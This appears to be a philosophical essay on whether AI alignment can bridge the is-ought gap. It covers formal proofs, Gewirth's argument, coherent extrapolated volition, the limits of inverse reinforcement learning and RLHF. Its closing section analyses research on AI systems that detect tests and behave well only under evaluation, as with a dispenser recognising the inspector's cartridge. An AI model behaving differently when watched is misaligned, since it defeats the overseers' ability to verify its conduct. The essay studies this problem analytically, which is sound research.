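Defenders of intent alignment can reply that they never meant it to cover all of ethics. They need only the weaker bridge principle that it is better for powerful AI systems to try to do what people want than to pursue their own aims. Most people would probably accept this. But the director can't conclude from it that "the dispenser acts as it ought", and how reassuring it is depends on which people the systems obey.

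Gabriel considers aligning AI with idealised wants, meaning what people would want if they were rational and informed. If "rational" only means good at choosing means to one's ends, this is still a factual property, but a person who is rational in this sense can have any ends, including hurting others, as Hume pointed out. Defining "rational" as having worthwhile ends rules out the murderous nurse as a counterexample, but "worthwhile" is a value word, so the property is no longer purely factual.

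### Defining "good" as a natural property

The engineers could instead define the value word itself. Naturalists hold that goodness is a natural property, and some have identified it with pleasure or the satisfaction of preferences. G. E. Moore argued against all such definitions in *Principia Ethica* (1903). If "good" meant "pleasant", then asking "this is pleasant, but is it good?" would be as pointless as asking "this is good, but is it good?" In fact, people can sensibly argue about the first question. Moore thought it would stay open whatever natural property replaced pleasure, and concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

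Moore considered defining good things as those we desire to desire. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article from an online reference work on alignment, similarly identifies what is right, for a given speaker, with what an idealised version of that speaker would want. The idealised speaker knows all the facts, has considered all the arguments, and has perfect self-knowledge and self-control. "What is right?" then becomes a partly logical and partly empirical question, which a powerful enough AI might answer. Moore would still have considered this an open question, because a speaker could learn exactly what their idealised self would want and still wonder whether it was right. They might, for example, suspect that they had a cruel streak that no amount of knowledge would cure.

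Modern naturalists reply that Moore's test detects only differences in meaning. Water is H₂O, yet "this is water, but is it H₂O?" was an open question for anyone who knew no chemistry. Goodness might likewise be a natural property that nobody could discover by thinking about the word "good". I see no good answer to this objection, at least when it is aimed at the claim that an open question rules out identity.

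Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected in the 1990s that "good" does not work like "water". If people on another planet used "water" for a liquid that was some other chemical, we would say that their word had a different meaning. But if they used "good" to praise and recommend things, as we do, while their use of the word tracked a different natural property, most of us would say that we disagreed with them about what is good. That would make little sense if the two words merely named two properties. Naturalists have replies to this objection, and philosophers have not settled the matter.

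A proof can rely on a definition of "acts as it ought" without settling whether that definition is right. Suppose one team of engineers defines the phrase, for a painkiller dispenser, as "never gives more than M in a day", and a rival team defines it as "controls the patient's pain whenever some dose would control it". The dispenser gives a dying patient 40 milligrams, and the patient is still in severe pain, although 60 would have controlled it. Lean accepts both the first team's proof that the dispenser acts as it ought and the second team's proof that it does not.

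The two theorems are consistent, as we can see by replacing each team's phrase with its definition. One theorem is then only about the dose, and the other only about the dose and the pain. Definitions of this kind are eliminable, which means that anything we can prove with them we can also prove without them, by writing the phrase out in full. So neither definition adds anything to what the engineers knew about the machine. To learn something that the doctor would dispute, the director needs a further premise, called a bridge principle, that the first team's definition captures what a dispenser really ought to do.

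A naturalist may be right that some such premise is true, and even that it states an identity, but the premise still needs support. Chemists could agree on which samples were water before they knew what water was made of, so they could study those samples to find out. The director and the doctor lack that starting point because they disagree about which cases the evaluative term applies to.

### Deriving an obligation from a promise

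In "How to Derive 'Ought' from 'Is'" (1964), John Searle offered an argument whose first line is a plain report of speech:

1. Jones tells Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones has undertaken an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
5. Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars.

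Searle knew that these lines don't follow from one another without further premises, which he supplied. The step to line 2 needs the premises that English speakers who say such words in normal conditions are promising, and that conditions were normal (Jones was not acting in a play, for instance). The step to line 3 needs the premise that to promise is to undertake an obligation, which Searle took to be true by definition. The last two steps need the premise that other things are equal, meaning that nothing has released Jones from the obligation or outweighed it. Searle held that none of these additions was a moral premise.

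Searle's argument relies on a distinction between brute facts, such as the weight of a banknote, and institutional facts, such as its being worth five dollars. Institutional facts exist only where people follow certain rules. He thought promising was an institution whose rules create obligations, much as the rules of baseball create runs.

R. M. Hare replied that accepting the rules of promising is itself a moral commitment. A visitor who thinks promising is a bad institution can still report that Jones promised, meaning that Jones performed the act that locals treat as binding. On this reading, line 2 is factual, but line 3 follows only if people ought to do what the institution requires. If Searle insisted that anyone who uses "promise" literally has already accepted that promises bind, the visitor could admit that Jones spoke the words in normal conditions but deny that Jones promised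 in this stronger sense. The step from line 1 to line 2 would then need the moral premise instead.

I think Hare's side has the better argument. Even if Searle were right, his argument would apply only to obligations that somebody had undertaken. The dispenser's manufacturer may have promised the hospital that the machine would never exceed M, but the doctor can't infer from this whether the hospital should have asked for that promise.

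### Gewirth's argument from agency

The visitor can reject the institution of promising. Alan Gewirth, an American moral philosopher, looked for a starting point that nobody who acts at all could reject, and set out the resulting argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). In outline, each agent has to reason as follows:

1. I act for some purpose that I have chosen.
2. I therefore regard the purpose as good, at least in the sense that I am motivated to achieve it.
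3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. My ground for this claim is only that I am an agent, so I must accept that every agent has the same right.

Gewirth called the conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires agents to act in accord with the rights of others to freedom and well-being as well as their own. An agent who denied it would contradict something they accept simply by acting.

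Critics usually object to the step from 4 to 5. A burglar needs the householder to stay asleep, but it does not follow that the householder ought to. An egoist could say, "I need my freedom and will fight for it, and I expect you to fight for yours", without claiming a right or contradicting anything. Gewirth's defenders reply that an agent who allows others to interfere is not treating its own needs as necessary. Most moral philosophers remain sceptical.

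Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, put the argument into the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Their aim was to show that computers can reason about a complicated ethical theory, and they did not set out to defend this one. (*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) later used the work as a case study for LogiKEy, a general framework for such encodings.)

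Fuenmayor and Benzmüller combined two logics. For obligations, they used a deontic logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones. It is built around conditional obligation, so it can handle cases like the nurse alert after an overdose. In this logic, nothing impossible or necessary is obligatory. For the word "I", they used David Kaplan's logic of expressions whose reference depends on who is speaking. Kaplan counts a sentence as valid if it is true whenever anyone utters it. "I am here now" is valid in this sense, although the speaker could have been somewhere else. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller treat this validity as a kind of a priori truth and use it to capture what an agent must accept from its own point of view.

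To make the proof go through, they had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated in this form:

- Being an agent is essential to whoever is one, so agents can recognise each other as agents.
- If A is possible, then A ought to be the case, given that it is a priori that A is good for some agent.
- If A ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible for A to be the case ("ought implies ought to can").
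- Somebody interferes with A exactly when A is not actually possible.

With these in place, the proof is short. My freedom and well-being are a priori good for me, so they ought to obtain. They therefore ought to be possible, so it ought to be that nobody interferes with them, which is how the formalisation defines my having a right to them. Isabelle can check the proof on an ordinary laptop in under a second. The model finder Nitpick also produced a model with one agent and two worlds, which confirms that the premises are consistent.

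Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the problems they found and fixed as minor, but for the is-ought gap, the premise about goodness is a major problem. In the formalisation, "good for an agent" covers whatever the agent values or is motivated to achieve. That is a psychological fact, and the premise turns it into an obligation. In the comments in *Theory GewirthArgument*, the Isabelle file with the full proof, they call it the weakest implicit premise they could find. They add that the proof would be less credible without the "a priori" condition, because the premise would then cover far more of what people happen to want.

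Without the premise about goodness, the remaining premises do not entail Gewirth's principle. Consider a model in which an agent acts on purposes, values them, and needs freedom and well-being to achieve them, but nothing is obligatory. Carmo and Jones's logic allows this because its rules only forbid certain obligations or derive new ones from existing ones. "Ought implies ought to can" is true because nothing ought to be the case. The other remaining premises don't mention obligation, and we can make them true too. But the agent has no right to anything, because a right is an obligation of non-interference. The premise about goodness is therefore what takes the argument from "is" to "ought".

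The formal version also shows where the egoist can object. The file contains a weak theorem, that each agent can truly say "I have a right to my freedom and well-being", and a strong one, that each agent must grant the same right to all agents. According to its comments, the generalisation from "I" to everyone uses only logic. That is true of the rules of inference, but the premise about goodness already applies to every agent from every agent's point of view, so what is necessarily good for you creates an obligation that I have to recognise. An egoist would accept that premise only for their own case, if at all.

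The premise about interference is also odd, because it implies that if a disease has made a patient's well-being impossible, somebody is interfering with that well-being. Gewirth presumably wanted to distinguish diseases from assaults, and a better formalisation might do so. People reading the argument in prose probably wouldn't notice that it needed a premise about this, which is a good reason to formalise moral arguments even when the result doesn't persuade anyone.

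### Resting AI safety on Gewirth

Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, propose building AI safety on this argument. Their main objection to alignment is that people disagree too much about values for it to have a well-defined target. They also expect an AI system to get better at escaping external constraints as it becomes more capable, whereas its rationality should only increase. If rationality commits every agent to Gewirth's principle, more rational systems will be safer. They think the principle would protect AI systems as well as people, and they wonder whether monitoring an AI's thoughts might violate its privacy.

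They would develop such systems in a sandbox where a system can act only by proving theorems. The tasks would progress from understanding formulas to word problems, then classical mathematics, and finally moral reasoning. They acknowledge that much of this is still a research plan.

Someone who sees that a set of premises entails an unwelcome conclusion can rationally reject one of them. An AI that followed the Isabelle proof but did not want to respect human freedom could therefore reject the premise about goodness, and a better reasoner would only find that premise sooner. Kornai and colleagues' argument requires that no rational agent can deny Gewirth's premises, but the formalisation does not establish this.

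Accepting a principle also doesn't guarantee acting on it. Kornai and colleagues call this "Hume's problem", after Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions. They consider an AI with a deductive part that proves theorems and a continuous part, such as a neural network, that learns by optimisation. Even if the deductive part proves Gewirth's principle, the continuous part may still control what the system does. They think that principles may need to override the passions, and plan to experiment with different designs. So even if Gewirth was right, an AI could still violate the principle by being inconsistent, as people often are. A safety proof would have to show separately that the system is never inconsistent in this way.

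The principle also gives little help with the dispenser. Kornai and colleagues list moral problems that a safe AI should be able to reason about, including giving opiates to a patient in pain, which helps now but may do harm later. They offer no solution. When ethicists disagree about which of two principles should take priority, Kornai and colleagues expect proofs relative to a chosen ordering, just as mathematicians prove theorems relative to axioms. That seems right, but choosing the ordering means choosing an evaluative premise.

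*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) takes a more modest route from reason to ethics. If my reasons justify an action for me, they must justify it for anyone else to whom they apply. Suppose I steal a watch from a shop because I want one and can get away with it. I cannot rationally believe that I would still get away with it if everyone with those reasons stole watches, so the theft fails the test. Ethics supplies the test, and facts determine whether an action passes. But the test is a disputable bridge principle. A nurse who eats lunch at two because the canteen is empty then could not expect it to be empty if everyone with the same reason came at two, so eating then fails the test even though it is not wrong.

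### Leaving the answer to a procedure

If nobody can prove which values are right, perhaps people can agree on how to choose them. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a procedure for a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. In the paper's opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B.

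Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to everyone alive. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, and it would act where those wishes agree. It would be more cautious where someone's extrapolated wishes were unpredictable, contradicted each other, or would baffle the person today. Agreement would depend on the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. It should also be easier to block an action than to get one approved.

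Yudkowsky rejected the simpler plan of giving the AI a short list of moral principles, partly because the programmers might get the list wrong. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who program a superintelligence to promote glorious deaths in battle. If they had used the extrapolation procedure instead, they might have found out that they would change their minds. The procedure is also only a starting point, because the AI would replace it or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes favoured another arrangement.

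Gabriel's argument for using a procedure comes from political philosophy. Gabriel argues that even someone who discovered the true moral theory would be unlikely to convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning. Building the theory into powerful AI would then impose it on people who reasonably disagreed. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different values can accept as fair, and considers three ways to find them.

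One procedure for choosing the principles AI should follow is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same principles for different reasons, as many do with human rights. Another is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing who they are or what they believe. Gabriel expects they would choose safety, probably some human control, and perhaps a rule that AI must benefit the worst-off. The remaining one is to combine people's actual views, by voting or adding up their preferences.

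Leaving the evaluative premise to a procedure does not automatically yield an answer. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy. It also found substantial disagreement about what the principles mean and how to apply them, and little input from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America. Voting and adding up preferences are subject to impossibility theorems, which show that no method of combining individual rankings meets a few mild conditions at once.

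### Who chooses the procedure?

The output of a procedure is a fact, such as how people voted, what they would choose behind a veil of ignorance, or what they would want if they knew more. To conclude that an AI ought to follow the output, we need the premise that it ought to follow whatever this procedure selects. We might justify this premise by saying that a second procedure selected the first, but that is another fact, and we then need the premise that the AI ought to follow whatever the second procedure selects. However many procedures we add, we still need a bridge principle, a premise that links the facts to what the AI ought to do.

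Yudkowsky and Gabriel both see the difficulty. Yudkowsky writes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", and that the programmers have to choose where the process starts. Gabriel's approach starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, which is a value judgement. He also mentions a possible regress when people have to decide how to vote. Gabriel wants the process to cope with widespread moral error, since past societies accepted serious injustices. This is sensible, but calling the outcome of a process an error requires a standard other than the process itself.

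A procedure can't end the regress just by endorsing itself, because rival procedures can do the same. Yudkowsky's procedure could endorse itself if people would want it to be used, but so could "do whatever Dennis wants" if Dennis is fond of power. Yudkowsky allows that different reasonable starting points might lead to different self-consistent procedures, in which case self-endorsement would be no reason to prefer one over another.

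The details of a procedure can also involve large moral choices. The Arbital proposal extrapolates the wishes of all living people but leaves out animals and the dead, partly because living people could still decide to protect animals if they came to think that right. A commenter lists rival schemes that weight people by their present influence, include everyone who has ever lived, or include future generations. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in one bargaining scheme, which gives all power to a random person if bargaining fails. Suppose that 1% of people would like to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. The 1% chance of hell is then as bad, on average, as the best future is good, so they could demand nearly everything in exchange for cooperating.

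The best reply to the regress is that people may agree on a procedure while disagreeing about values. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree that experiments can settle it. Each would object to an AI with the other's figure built in, but both could accept one that worked out the figure from evidence. Similarly, Alice and Bob may have different morals, but neither can easily persuade everyone else that an AI should follow only Alice's wishes or only Bob's, so extrapolating everyone's wishes is an obvious compromise.

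The comparison is only partly convincing. Both scientists can check that experiments have worked in the past, and a result about the electron's mass doesn't usually threaten anyone's way of life. People who expect to lose under a moral procedure have a reason to reject it in advance. The commenter on Arbital's article points out that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of many people involved in AI, including researchers, investors and regulators, and so might not prevent a conflict. Arbital's article says that most people's extrapolated wishes might be selfish and cruel, and suggests giving a veto to those who contributed to the project. The veto may be wise, but it would leave the final moral judgement to the people who built the system.

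Still, people accept the results of elections and court cases that they think are mistaken, and something similar could work in the hospital. Suppose an ethics committee sets the dispenser's limit under rules the staff have agreed to. The engineers can prove that the machine stays within the limit, and the staff can adopt the bridge principle that a dispenser acts as it ought to if it keeps to this limit. The doctor may accept this principle and still argue that the committee should raise the limit for dying patients.

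## Can the evaluative premise be learned from human behaviour?

An ethics committee cannot set a separate limit for every patient and every machine, so a machine could instead try to infer what people value from their behaviour. The hospital's records include thousands of times when a patient asked for the drug or a nurse changed a dose, and those choices presumably reflect what patients and nurses care about.

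Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to recover values from choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. The inverse problem is to find the reward function behind observed behaviour. This can work on a large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the field and its counterpart in economics, describes a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

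### A person as a planner and a reward function

People often fail to get what they want because they reason badly, so their behaviour depends on both their wants and their reasoning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models both mathematically. A reward function R represents what the person wants by giving each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. A planner p represents the person's reasoning, including every bias and mistake, by turning a reward function into a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in each state. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

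Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy perfectly, so more observation would not help. The observer still learns nothing about the person's reward function, because for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. This holds because one possible planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

Two states and two actions are enough to see the problem. Suppose a patient's pain is either mild or severe, and the patient can press the dispenser's button or wait. This patient waits when the pain is mild and presses when it is severe. All of the following pairs fit:

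| Planner | Mild, press | Mild, wait | Severe, press | Severe, wait | What the patient wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: outputs this policy for any R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Greedy: picks the higher reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | exactly what they do |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lower reward | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | the opposite of what they do |
| Timid: greedy, but never presses for mild pain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | relief from all pain |

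Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate, and an observer can construct them for any policy. The timid pair describes a more ordinary case, in which a patient would like a dose for mild pain but is too afraid of addiction to ask. Any other four numbers would also fit if combined with the indifferent planner.

A machine trying to give this patient what they want would act differently in each case. If the patient is greedy, it should give the drug only for severe pain. If the patient is timid, it should offer some for mild pain too. If the patient is anti-greedy, it should give the drug for mild pain and withhold it for severe pain.

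The machine also can't choose a policy that guarantees low regret. Its regret is the reward it would have collected by doing the best thing for R, minus the reward it does collect. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which says that for any policy the machine follows, there is some R for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have. This follows from comparing the R that allows the largest regret with −R. If totals are measured by R, the machine's regret under R is the best possible total minus its own total, and its regret under −R is its own total minus the worst possible total. These two regrets add up to the best total minus the worst, which is the largest possible regret, so at least one of them is at least half of that. For example, if the machine can either give or withhold a dose, and the reward for each could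 be anything from −1 to 1, a wrong choice can lead to a regret of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected regret to 1, and no policy does better.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities, such as the fact that adding a constant to every reward changes no preference. Some others disappear if one watches a rational person in enough different environments. More environments do not help here, because the observer can still interpret the patient as anti-greedy in any new situation by assuming that they want the opposite of whatever they do there.

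### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Occam's razor seems like it should rule out the hypothesis that the patient is anti-greedy. Armstrong and Mindermann test this by defining the complexity of a planner and reward function as the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair gives the policy, so the program for a pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each degenerate pair needs only a few lines beyond the policy itself. The greedy pair, for example, adds "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then pick the highest". The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the simplest explanations possible.

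The true pair of planner and reward function also has a counterpart of nearly the same length. In the counterpart, every reward has the opposite sign, and the planner reverses the signs again before it starts planning, so the behaviour is the same even though the wants are opposite. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish someone who wants to be healthy and mostly succeeds from someone who wants to be ill and mostly fails.

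These results depend on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the true pair is very short. They hold for any language that can express steps like "reverse the sign" briefly, as ordinary languages can. Counting running time as well as length makes little difference.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that this pair has to include the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about which choices are irrational. The conjecture is plausible, but the problem does not depend on it, because the twin with reversed signs exists either way.

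They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about a person's rewards or rationality that cannot be derived from observing behaviour. People make such assumptions constantly. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. She may want money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confident manner, that he has the better hand. The call is consistent with both reward functions, though they are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. Even then, one would have to know that the variable labelled "probability of winning" actually represents that probability, and human brains have no such labels.

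### Is this the is-ought problem?

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of the is-ought problem, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function R as the "ought". This is only partly right. If what the patient wants is a fact about the patient's mind, then a statement about R is descriptive, like the claim that a system is intent-aligned. The result then concerns inferring a fact about psychology from facts about behaviour. Such inferences can fail for reasons unrelated to values, as when a doctor cannot tell from a cough which of two infections a patient has.

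The gap between behaviour and wants is separate from the gap between wants and what ought to be, so closing one leaves the other open. If a perfect brain scanner showed that the dying patient wants 60 milligrams, the director could accept the scan and still hold that the dispenser ought to stop at 40. And even if everyone agreed that the dispenser ought to give patients what they want, the hospital would still not know whether the patient who waits through mild pain wants a dose.

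The comparison with Hume is still useful because some normative assumptions are evaluative. "Patients usually press the button when they want a dose" is an ordinary psychological hypothesis, even if behaviour alone cannot confirm it, but the patient's fear of addiction is harder to classify. We can treat the fear as a mistake that keeps the patient from what they want, as the timid pair does, or as part of what they want, as the greedy pair does. A psychologist could find out whether the patient has false beliefs about addiction and whether better information would reduce the fear. But if a well-informed patient is still afraid and wishes they were not, calling one of these attitudes their real preference seems to require a judgement about which deserves more respect. Armstrong and Mindermann define a "reasonable" pair as one that fits human judgements about rationality, and some of those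 judgements are about how people ought to think.

### How much do the standard assumptions achieve?

Most researchers avoid the problem by assuming a particular planner. They usually assume Boltzmann rationality, which means that people choose better options more often but with some randomness. In one common version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. Suppose a patient in severe pain presses nine times out of ten, and ignore any later consequences. Then pressing is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more than waiting. This result depends on the assumed planner, because a patient who noisily avoided what they wanted would also press nine times out of ten if pressing were worth 2.2 less than waiting.

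Even with a fixed planner, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust explain that one can pick any function h of the state, add the expected discounted value of h in the next state to each action's reward, and subtract the value of h in the present state, without changing the person's behaviour. This ambiguity is harmless until the environment changes. If the hospital switches to a faster-acting drug, two reward functions that fitted the old records equally well can lead to different predictions about when patients will press.

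Rawat and Rust survey several remedies. Researchers can assume that they know the reward of one action in each state, but if this assumption is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong even though the model still fits the data perfectly. They can also observe people in two environments that work differently enough, which determines the reward function up to a constant. Some predictions about new situations are the same under every reward function that fits the data. But these remedies assume that the person is roughly rational in the way the model specifies.

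*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what happens when the assumed model of human behaviour is slightly wrong. It covers three standard models: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and a close relative of Boltzmann rationality. Each includes a discount factor, which sets how much less a person values later rewards. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be close to the person's real one. The error can reach 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance between reward functions, and at 0.5 the two functions are nearly unrelated. Small errors about how actions change the environment can have the same effect. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate,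 2024) considers people who discount hyperbolically, as psychologists think most people do, and finds that their behaviour generally does not reveal enough to identify the best policy for them.

These are worst-case results. Because h can be arbitrarily large, a tiny mismatch in discounting always leads to a large error for some reward functions, but real people may not have those reward functions. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors and better models led to smaller ones.

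Some later results are more encouraging. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) shows that when a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the goal of a task, the learned reward carries over to new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate, because the demonstrator still follows the assumed choice model exactly, but for a slightly different reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that the person's behaviour is fixed and infers rewards from someone who is still learning, under weaker assumptions than noisy optimality.

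If the model of how people choose is wrong, the hospital would still get a precise table of numbers, possibly with no sign of the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the reward implied by the model is still well defined in that case but may not be the person's own.

Researchers can also try to measure the planner separately. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers watched people perform tasks with known rewards, then estimated how noisy their choices were or what they believed. One such project estimated people's driving skill, taking it as known that hitting obstacles is undesirable. This approach is sensible, but "drivers don't want to hit obstacles" is a normative assumption, though nobody is likely to dispute it. The approach also assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes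 in other settings, such as a hospital, as they do in the experiment.

### Could a machine share our assumptions about one another?

Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few weak assumptions about planners and rewards would be enough, with data supplying the rest. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest one such assumption, resource rationality, which is that people's apparent mistakes come from making good use of limited time and brainpower. Someone who acts from habit, for example, may be saving the effort of planning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this assumption may avoid the problem that makes simplicity insufficient.

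The reply rules out the anti-greedy patient, who puts as much effort into failing as other people put into succeeding, but not the greedy patient, who wants exactly what they do. The greedy patient is perfectly rational and needs hardly any brainpower. To prefer the explanation that the patient is timid, the observer also needs an assumption about wants, such as that people generally dislike even mild pain. That assumption is weak and almost certainly true of most patients, so the reply largely succeeds for cases like this one. It helps less when people disagree about what is normal to want.

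Large language models may already have such assumptions. Novels, letters and medical notes are full of remarks like "she was in pain but didn't like to ask". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human text may pick up approximate versions of our evaluative concepts, such as helpfulness. Such a model could interpret the patient much as a nurse would, without anyone having to write down the nurse's assumptions.

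Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to text, because speaking and writing are behaviour too. Some planner would make everything people have written fit the hypothesis that they want to suffer and lie about it. Anyone who learns about wants from text has assumed that people mostly mean what they say. But a model can use that assumption without proving it, just as nurses do. In practice, text may close much of the gap between behaviour and wants. It cannot do the same for the is-ought gap, because the fact that people call something helpful does not imply that a machine ought to do it.

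### "Machines ought to have our values"

The obvious bridge principle is that machines ought to have the values people have. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, agree that this premise would make the argument valid but reject it for two reasons. First, people cheat a little, and machines that copied them would do harm. Second, people don't want to have all the values they observe in others, so the premise conflicts with the values machines would adopt under it.

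Kim and colleagues call this kind of copying mimetic. Their main example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon produced racist and misogynistic tweets. Another is a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It behaved well because its designers had let it learn from considerate people, and that choice of whom to copy was an evaluative judgement. Kim and colleagues also imagine a "demon wheelchair" that learned on a crowded New York street instead. Voting is open to the same objection, because a correctly counted vote can still produce a wrong decision. In 1838, the delegates to a Pennsylvania convention voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote.

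The objection is strongest against machines that copy what people do. It is weaker against inverse reinforcement learning, which is meant to infer what people want, because someone who cheats may wish they didn't. A defender could therefore replace the premise with "machines ought to have the values that people endorse on reflection". That is close to extrapolated volition and open to the same objections. Kim and colleagues prefer to anchor machines to intrinsic values such as honesty and fairness, and to use observation only for the facts needed to apply them. This makes the evaluative premise explicit, but someone still has to choose the values and defend them.

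*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) extends the complaint to the main ways of training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind of answer that people picked. Spizzirri points out that the data record only the choice, and would be the same whether the person acted on a moral conviction, acted on a whim or misunderstood the question. This is mostly the earlier problem of inferring what people want from what they do, since a whim and a misunderstanding are both facts about the person. But even a complete account of what these people prefer would not settle what the model ought to do.

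Developers can instead write a constitution, a list of principles in plain language, and train the model on answers it has revised to comply with them. Spizzirri accepts that the principles are normative but argues that the training signal is still descriptive, because the model learns only which revisions count as compliant. The signal is descriptive, but this is not an is-ought problem, because Hume's law limits what can be inferred from factual premises, not what can cause a person or a program to follow a rule. A new nurse, for example, learns the hospital's rules partly from being corrected. The developers supplied the evaluative premises when they wrote the constitution, and whether the training makes the model act on them is an empirical question.

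Spizzirri also answers the objection that we don't have to derive values from data, because we can assume a normative framework and use the data to estimate its parameters. Assistance games, such as the off-switch game, do this by assuming that a person has a utility function and letting the machine learn about it through interaction. Spizzirri replies that this only moves the is-ought gap, because assuming that human values take the form of a utility function is already a normative commitment. That commitment is mistaken if the philosopher Isaiah Berlin was right that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure.

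The reply is correct, but it is a weak criticism, since people can read and dispute an explicit assumption. Berlin's point is more damaging because it gives a reason to think this particular assumption is false.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues develop that criticism by arguing against the view that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents should do so, and that AI systems should satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. A person choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort without political freedom may have no preference either way and yet not regard the options as equal. They add that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable.

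Their alternative is to align each AI system with standards suited to its social role, which the people affected should negotiate. For the dispenser, patients, doctors and pharmacists might agree on standards of good pain relief. Observation could show which standards people already apply and where they disagree. But the hospital would still need the premise that a dispenser ought to meet these standards, which is similar to the premise behind the ethics committee.

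### Inferring an AI system's values from its behaviour

The gap between behaviour and wants also appears when people do the watching and a machine is the one observed. Developers test a system, see that it behaves well, and conclude that it is aligned. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, examines this inference. An alignment hypothesis, here, specifies how a system would behave in every possible interaction. The theorem makes three assumptions:

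- the testers see the system's behaviour in only a limited set of interactions;
- the system's behaviour may depend on signs that a test is under way;
- two different hypotheses agree on everything in the test but disagree elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no test of this kind can determine which hypothesis is true, because every result the testers could see has the same probability under both. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability, though both hypotheses are descriptive. The problem would arise even if everyone agreed on what good behaviour was.

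The theorem's conclusion is close to its third assumption, and the proof does not require the system to be sensitive to tests. But such sensitivity explains why running more of the same tests may not help. For example, a dispenser that recognised the inspector's test cartridge could pass any number of inspections and still exceed the limit on the ward. Santos-Grueiro does not present the theorem as a universal impossibility result, and accepts that tests can find faults and show how a system behaves under the conditions tested.

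A further result, more useful to testers, limits how much a system's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. Let I be the information, in nats, that the system's observations carry about which of the two it is in. The probability of any action can then differ between them by at most √(2I). If I is 0.02, the difference is at most 0.2, or 20 percentage points. Testers can therefore learn more about real use by making their tests harder to recognise. This is difficult because the system's observations include the tasks themselves, and testers cannot safely reproduce every situation that matters.

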